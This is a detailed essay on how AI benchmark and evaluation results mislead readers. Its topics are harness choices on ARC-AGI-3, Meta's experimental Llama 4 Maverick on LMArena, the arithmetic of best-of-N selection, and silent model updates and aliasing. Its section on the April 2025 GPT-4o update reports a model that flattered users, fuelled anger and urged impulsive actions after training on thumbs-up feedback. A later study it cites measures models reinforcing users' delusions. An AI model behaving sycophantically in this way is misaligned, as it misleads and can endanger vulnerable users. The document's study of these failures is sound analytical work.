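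Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer test of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them in the formal language Lean. No sponsor could have had an answer key when Epoch chose the problems, because nobody had solved them.

The harness still causes disputes. ARC-AGI-3, the current ARC test, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. With the official harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

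ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which has the extra features. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Both set-ups are reasonable, because the standard one treats every company's model alike and the adapter lets a model use its provider's own features.

ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them, but news reports left out the labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

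OpenAI's own announcement changed both before and after publication. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft OpenAI gave to journalists listed 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page listed 99.99%. ARC Prize's results with the adapter include 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher-scoring setting. Rivals' scores also changed. On one evaluation, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours on launch day and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but this does not address the changes made after the page was public.

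### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, which has since renamed itself Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A plain average of wins would flatter a model that met weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It estimates one rating for each model, choosing all the ratings together so that they fit the recorded votes as well as possible. On the usual scale for such ratings, leaving ties aside,

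P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should win about 64% of their battles, and with a 17-point lead it should win about 52%. Two models can be compared without a direct battle if other models connect them. The method assumes that the ratings are transitive, so a model that beats B should also beat any model B beats, and that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

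When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on this leaderboard. That put Maverick second. The model that people could download was a different version. Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

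LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Ranks can exaggerate differences when many models have similar ratings, and The Decoder noted that the gaps were often marginal. Still, a buyer who saw the earlier second-place ranking and got the released model had reason to complain.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In these, the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth, still near the top, so style accounted for only part of its popularity.

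LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was customised to please human voters. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet stabilised their Llama 4 installations. This may explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but it does not address Meta's choice to advertise the rating of a model other than the one it released.

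The article in heise online noted that no rule specifically forbade customised models, and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. But a year earlier LMSYS (2024), the group then running the arena, had published rules that limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could access. On their face, these rules should have excluded the experimental version. LMArena shares responsibility for the confusion, and it promised to revise its policies.

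### Private tests before release

About three weeks after the Maverick launch, Singh and colleagues argued that the leaderboard had a wider problem. They analysed about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample of battles collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the main arena before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google had tested. Counting the separate leaderboard for image tasks raised Meta's total to 43.

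A company could test many variants under anonymous labels, see their scores, and release only the one it liked, while the other scores stayed private. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured providers knew they could do this, and found no private models from academic laboratories.

The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. When the team trained a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

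Several of the paper's contributors, including its first author, worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They disclosed this. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere that year. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the improvement on it does not show an equal gain among human voters. That objection is sound, but it does not settle how much companies gain from seeing voters' prompts.

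The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing inflates a rating. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report a simulated increase of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere they report about 50 points from testing 20. Arena answered that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that the effect was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

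Cohere had also tried it on the live site, submitting two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

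### How much the best of several scores is inflated

To calculate the size of this selection effect, suppose a company tests N variants with the same true rating μ. Each observed rating equals μ plus a measurement error. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The highest observed rating is below some value x only if all N ratings are below x. Its distribution is therefore

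P(highest rating ≤ x) = [Φ((x − μ) / σ)]^N

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average of this distribution is μ + c × σ, and the constant c depends only on N:

c = ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the normal density and the integral is over all z. For N = 10, c is about 1.54, so the top-scoring of ten equally good variants will on average appear 1.54σ better than it is. The last column below uses σ = 11 rating points, which corresponds to the margins of roughly ±22 on the scores of Cohere's identical models.

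| Variants tested | Average inflation | Inflation if σ = 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

More votes reduce σ. For a model that wins half its battles against opponents with well-known ratings, 3,000 votes give a σ of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 equally good variants would then be inflated by about 14 points, close to Arena's estimate of 11. Measurement error alone would add 100 points to the highest of ten scores only if σ were about 65, far more than the margins in Cohere's experiment suggest.

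Real variants, however, differ in quality, so part of the winner's gain is real. If their true ratings also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the winner's observed rating exceeds the family's average by c × √(σ² + τ²) on average, and the share of that gap due to error is σ² / (σ² + τ²). With ten variants and both standard deviations at 11 points, the winner appears 24 points better than average, and about 12 of those points are due to error. Arena can fairly argue that private testing helps companies find their better models, but the published rating still includes this error.

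If the same unusual group of voters rates all the variants, the variants share some of the same error. That shared error doesn't affect which variant scores highest, so picking the best one inflates the score less than it would if the errors were independent.

Rescoring the chosen variant removes the inflation. The company picks the winner from the first round, and the site then collects new votes and calculates a rating from those alone. The new errors are independent of the errors that decided the choice, so they still average zero:

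E[new rating of the chosen variant] = μ + 0 = μ

If the site keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the inflation shrinks more slowly. About half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old, and about a tenth when there are nine times as many.

The released version of Maverick needed its own rating because it was a different model from the experimental version. New votes on the experimental version would not have solved the problem, because voters liked its style and would probably have continued to like it.

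### Arena's rules since 2025

In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes, if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Willison had objected that an earlier response didn't address the central point, that companies could try dozens of models and publish only the best result.

Arena's rules in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply the label more widely. Any model that a company tested anonymously before release now gets a preliminary score until it has "enough" fresh votes. The rules do not give a number for "enough" or state that Arena discards the earlier votes.

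Arena will list a model before its general release only if the provider confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical and commits publicly to a release within two weeks. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses what Meta did, but Arena still relies at first on the provider's confirmation.

Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a provider choose a system prompt for testing a public model. With a special prompt, a model could earn a rating that did not apply to what customers use. The October version of the rules also closed this smaller gap by dropping the sentence that allowed it.

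Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither of these stricter measures. Providers may still test as many unreleased variants as Arena's system can handle and withdraw any of them before the rating stabilises. The leaderboard does not show how many variants a company tried before choosing which one to release.

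## Behaviour changes under an unchanged name: ChatGPT and GPT-4o

The o3 and Maverick scores came from models that already differed from the released versions at launch. A company can also change a model after release and keep its name, which makes even a careful test of the public version out of date.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's API offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so the researchers could send identical prompts to both. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. A customer who requested GPT-4 without naming a snapshot would get the new version whenever OpenAI updated the model.

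| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
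| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The changes went in both directions, and the two models often moved in opposite ways. On an opinion survey of 1,506 questions, GPT-4 answered 97.6% in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question but changed 27% of its opinions. Repeat runs of the same GPT-3.5 version changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains at most a small part of the shift.

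A small change in a score can also hide how many answers changed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. A hospital that had checked the model's answers to particular questions in March could not have relied on those checks in June.

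### Lost ability or changed behaviour

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test with only primes cannot distinguish skill from a habit of answering "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that the models listed possible divisors without dividing by them, and that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

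The revised paper added 500 composites, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table, but these figures still fit the objection. The new composites came from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only those and called every other number prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 composites right, scoring 83.7%. A model that called everything composite would score 50%. The test cannot show whether GPT-4 used either shortcut.

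The happy-number result is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. In March, an instruction to work step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. In June, the same instruction raised it only from 32.0% to 35.2%, because the model had largely stopped writing out the steps, and its average reply shrank from 2,163 characters to 10.

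Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with some suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They explain that models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Companies regularly adjust behaviour afterwards through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. The June version may still have been able to count happy numbers, given a prompt that made it write out the steps.

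The coding results show the same distinction. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly. The number of directly usable programs fell from 26 of 50 in March to 5 in June, a drop too large to be chance. The change would have broken any software that ran the model's replies without cleaning them first. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 35 of the June programs passed, but with so few problems, that improvement over March could be chance.

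The study shows that a result for a given prompt can stop holding within three months, not that GPT-4 lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that such changes break products and make research hard to reproduce. The size of the change depends on the task. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%.

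### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Within a year it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. On 25 April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another update that "improved both intelligence and personality", quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

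The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who rely on the chatbot emotionally or have mental health difficulties.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

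An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest answer. With weights of 0.6 for the main signal and 0.4 for the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the flattering answer.

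OpenAI ran its usual checks before release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare reactions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

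None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were also a weak check for sycophancy because they recorded users' immediate approval, which was close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

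OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and reversed it the following week. During those days, the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT covered several configurations:

| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o got |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | The earlier or the updated version, depending on the rollout |
| 25–27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The updated version with a changed system prompt |
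| 28–29 April | The updated or the earlier version, depending on the rollback |
| From about 29 April | The earlier version |

OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night because it could do so quickly. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list known limitations.

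OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain some evidence of closer monitoring. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected more flagged content. But on 10 January 2026 it unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at the "Extended" setting in ChatGPT, and it did not restore the earlier level until 4 February. Anyone who tested that setting between those dates was testing a model that reasoned for less time than it previously had under the same label.

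### What a finding about "GPT-4o" refers to

ChatGPT displayed the same model name throughout the April episode. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that users could not tell which version they had, and that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. A study that correctly reported low sycophancy in "GPT-4o" on 20 April could have misled a reader on 26 April.

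The name GPT-4o had further meanings in the API. When the April update appeared, developers could not yet use it through the API, so an API test that weekend would have missed the fault. Schmalbach reports in *OpenAI Forks GPT-4 into Separate ChatGPT and API Models* that in August 2024 the alias gpt-4o pointed to the May 2024 snapshot. OpenAI also offered a newer August snapshot and chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that followed the version in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) called that alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

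OpenAI later moved gpt-4o to the August snapshot. A user asked when that had happened in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to at the time of the reply, but that list doesn't show which snapshot an older experiment used.

Even an alias designed to match ChatGPT may not reproduce its behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT, and the team repeated the conversations through the API. Human graders scored harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as suggesting professional help.

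GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through chatgpt-4o-latest and 7.4 in ChatGPT itself. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. In ChatGPT the model also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the underlying model was the same in both places, as OpenAI's documentation implied, but could not check this. ChatGPT's system prompt, safety filters or routing may explain the gap.

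Nobody can now repeat the ChatGPT half of that test on GPT-4o, because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. If a finding names only "GPT-4o", readers therefore need to know at least when and where the model was tested to tell which system the finding described. For tests run in late April 2025, even that may not be enough.

### Later measurements of changing models

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results reversed under one API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In mid-August 2025, an earlier set of tests recorded roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When the team used the same 14 opening prompts in early October, protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's API results were about the same in both rounds, so a difference in the test set-up is a less likely explanation.

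On 3 October, OpenAI had announced an update to GPT-5 Instant that was meant to improve its responses to people in distress. This would explain the reversal if the update had reached the API alias by the second round. If so, OpenAI had disclosed the change, but someone who knew only the alias would have found two contradictory results under one name.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) covers a longer period. Over 18 months, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT models to predict materials' band gaps, using the same prompts and test set. A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The researchers calculated each model's typical error in every round, then measured how far the most unusual round was from that model's average.

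The largest deviation was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average error was 1.9 electronvolts, so a 43% deviation is about 0.8 electronvolts. The study does not separate chance variation from the effects of model updates, so the smaller percentages may partly reflect chance.

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o jump to a change in the API endpoint on 20 November 2024, which is also the date of one of OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshots. Their results table lists the model only as "GPT-4o", so a reader cannot tell whether an alias was redirected to a different snapshot or the team began using a newer one. They recommend that other researchers report exact version strings and test dates.

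The most abrupt failure occurred in a study of machine translation, *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026), which used several models to translate the daily records of Korea's royal secretariat from 1623 to 1910. In the original run, the model reached through the alias gemma-4-26b-a4b-it completed all 300 documents. Later in the study, with identical code, settings and prompts, the mean output from the same alias fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of the 300 outputs were empty.

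The model had begun to write out its reasoning before the translation, and this reasoning counted towards the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. In many cases it used all the tokens before the translation began. The team tried three ways to turn the reasoning off, and the API rejected all of them. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens solved the problem for most documents, but 34 still did not finish.

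The model returned empty outputs because it had run out of space to answer. If a benchmark had scored them as wrong translations, the model would have appeared to lose most of its ability to read classical Korean records. Bae and colleagues left the model out of a later replication because they could no longer reproduce its earlier behaviour.

These cases do not show how often such changes happen, since researchers are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than about a year in which little changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) took a more systematic approach, checking 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It recorded each model's probabilities for possible first tokens, looked for sudden shifts, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. It had no independent record of when changes occurred, so it flagged only shifts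 that were very large compared with an endpoint's normal variation.

Customers often cannot look up which model an alias points to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only two of nine providers published a central list linking aliases to dated snapshots. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has pointed the name deepseek-chat to several models in succession since May 2024. A dated snapshot rules out this kind of planned switch. However, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that disappeared between May and June 2026 under the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

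### Comparing two products when the versions are unknown

Unknown versions make it especially hard to compare two products. Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts to each of two customer-service chatbots. Product A fails 12% of them and product B fails 7%. The report gives the product names but no versions, and a buyer reads it three months later.

The observed difference is 5 percentage points. If the prompts are independent, its standard error is

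√(0.12 × 0.88 / 300 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 300) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. The 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.4, or about 0.3 to 9.7 points. It excludes zero, so the test supports the claim that product B failed less often when the tester ran it.

The buyer, however, will use the current versions. Suppose each product's failure rate may have moved by up to 2 points in either direction since the test. The difference between them could have shrunk by 4 points, if A improved by 2 and B got worse by 2, or grown by 4 if the opposite happened. Allowing for both extends the interval by 4 points at each end, to about −3.7 to 13.7, so product A might now be the better one.

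| Prompts per product | Interval for the tested versions | Interval if each rate may have moved 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 to 9.7 | −3.7 to 13.7 |
| 3,000 | 3.5 to 6.5 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| 30,000 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| No limit | 5 exactly | 1 to 9 |

With 3,000 prompts per product, the wider interval still includes zero. Excluding zero takes about 6,600 prompts per product, and the interval will be at least 8 points wide however many prompts are used. If each product's rate may have moved by 2.5 points or more, even unlimited testing of the old versions cannot show which product is better now.

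Testing more prompts reduces only the sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of cases. It measures the tested version more precisely but provides no information about what the company changed afterwards. The allowance of 2 points is a guess, and it would have been far too small for several of the changes Chen and colleagues measured. A larger sample can also mislead a buyer who takes its narrow published interval as evidence that the comparison is still reliable.

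The buyer would do better to rerun the original 300 prompts on the current versions. That would give an interval about as narrow as the one from 30,000 prompts on the old versions, without having to guess how much either product had changed.

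## What a dated model name fixes: the 2026 study of OpenAI's system fingerprints

Unlike a buyer, someone checking an old result needs a model name that still gives access to the old system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer names that they describe as fixed or stable, but less stays the same under these names than a reader might expect, and the companies retire them in different ways.

### Naming rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

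The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's page on model IDs and Google's list of Gemini models.

| Company | Names that can move to another model | Names described as fixed or stable | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aliases, such as gpt-4o and chat-latest | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Before retirement: six months for most models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews |
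| Anthropic | Undated names of models before the 4.6 generation, such as claude-opus-4-5 | All dated IDs, and undated IDs from the 4.6 generation on | Before retirement: at least 60 days |
| Google | "Latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest | "Stable" names, such as gemini-3.5-flash | Two weeks before a "latest" name moves or a preview model is deprecated |

OpenAI's notice periods cover model retirements, but not changes to the snapshot an alias points to. On 13 January 2026, it switched the voice-model alias gpt-realtime-mini to a snapshot from December 2025. OpenAI recorded the switch in its changelog that day and gave the older snapshot's dated name for customers who still needed it. In its API reference, which Apidog mirrors, OpenAI tells customers to expect the same prompt to work differently on different snapshots. It recommends that they use pinned versions and run their own evaluations.

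OpenAI can still change the serving software without changing a model's name, as it did when it repaired GPT-6 Sol's image encoding. In February 2026 it also made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API, and said that the weights had not changed.

Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but it allows changes to its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. "Configuration" here therefore can't cover everything that affects an answer.

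Google makes the weakest promise, saying only that stable models "usually don't change". In July 2026 it used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name. On 8 October it deprecated that model and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It also deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released only eight weeks earlier, and sent requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash.

Rerouting requests was a change of practice for stable models. At the end of 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning a model off completely, making its endpoint unavailable. In September 2026, Google said that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that from 1 December it would route gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, and gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite, according to Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls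 Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026). Google will also route requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on 13 October, to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Firerun argues that a silent reroute is worse for customers than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an error on the first day. The same problem affects researchers who try to repeat Anthropic's political even-handedness test of November 2025. The test covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gemini-2.5-pro, with Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so a script that requests either model from Anthropic's API now gets an error. Under Google's plan, the same script's requests to gemini-2.5-pro will get answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, unless they include a setting that the newer model rejects.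 Someone who missed the notice could publish those answers as a replication.

The old Claude models may stay available longer on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, which set their own retirement dates. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for continuing studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

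### Referential stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis offer a precise way to describe these differences. They start with an identifier i, such as a model name, and a set of possible configurations. A resolution r is whatever process leads from the identifier to a configuration:

r(i; c) = s

Here c is one observation, such as a request from a particular user at a particular time, and s is the configuration that handles it. If the identifier does not resolve to any configuration, the result is ⊥.

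An identifier is stable over a context if every observation in that context leads to the same result. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination. Stability therefore depends on how someone intends to use a claim. A name may be stable during an afternoon of testing but not over the year in which people cite the results.

Model names can be compared to the labels in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing one character in a file produces a different hash, so a given hash always leads everyone to the same contents. A branch name such as "main" moves to the new commit whenever someone adds one. Developers mark releases with tags, which by convention stay where they are, but someone with the right access can move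 or delete them.

In these terms, an alias such as chat-latest works like a branch. A dated snapshot is closest to a tag, because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps a promise. No widely used name for a hosted model works like a hash, which users could check for themselves.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is "unbound". Suppose a tester reports that an assistant passed 180 of 200 emergency prompts. The report contains two assertions:

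- Some configuration passed 180 of the prompts.
- A reader who uses the same name will reach that configuration.

If only the second is false, the claim is unbound. It may still be true of the system the tester used, but the reader cannot use the name to reach that system.

A claim about a model becomes unbound, meaning it no longer points to the configuration tested, when the model's name returns an error or is silently rerouted. A retired Claude ID maps to no configuration (⊥) and returns an error that the reader can see, whereas a rerouted Gemini name returns a normal-looking answer from a different configuration.

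Claims that aren't tied to a specific model version also cause trouble for regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without that information, a regulator can confirm that the current product behaves better but cannot link the original finding to a particular system.

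Under the paper's definitions, a name is stable only if it leads to the same configuration every time, and unstable only if it leads to "more than one materially different configuration". A name that leads to two configurations with only harmless differences is therefore neither stable nor unstable, which matters for interpreting the paper's experiment.

### The test of OpenAI's fingerprints

For some models, OpenAI's API returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) says it identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on OpenAI's servers. The code changes if a customer changes the request settings or OpenAI updates its serving infrastructure, which OpenAI said might happen "a few times a year". If that were still true, a tester could record the fingerprint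 with each result, and a later reader could check whether the system was the same.

In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an early post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting two different fingerprints for the same model name within four requests.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked this on a much larger scale. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names, in batches of 100 requests. Every request used the same prompt, the same seed (a number meant to make the random choices in an answer repeatable) and a temperature of 0, so that the model would favour the most probable word at each step. All the requests came from one account in the United States, over a stable internet address. Because nothing on the customer's side varied, any change in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's.

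| Model name | Kind of name | Different fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Every model name in the study, dated or not, returned at least 37 different fingerprints in two months, far more than "a few times a year" would suggest. Dated snapshots returned fewer than the aliases that pointed to them.

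The fingerprints could have varied because OpenAI replaced one configuration with another over time, or because it ran several at once and sent each request to whichever was free. The published totals combine the whole period, but they still show that OpenAI ran several at once. Each name had 116 batches, and four of the six names returned more than 116 different fingerprints, so at least one batch for each of those four must have contained more than one fingerprint. A 200-prompt test run on these models in the same period could easily have reached several configurations, and its score would then be an average over them.

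The fingerprints did contain some information about aliases. The alias gpt-4o had 137 fingerprints and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 129, of which they shared 121. This large overlap is expected, since the alias points to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name. A tester who had recorded only "gpt-4o" and a set of fingerprints could therefore have identified the snapshot that answered by comparing that set with fingerprints collected from each snapshot at the same time.

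The match was looser for GPT-4.1. The alias and the snapshot shared 156 fingerprints, but another 67 appeared only under the alias. OpenAI may have served the alias from a wider range of machines, or sent some of its requests elsewhere. The overlap figures count each distinct fingerprint once, however often it appeared, so they do not show what share of the alias's traffic carried the extra 67.

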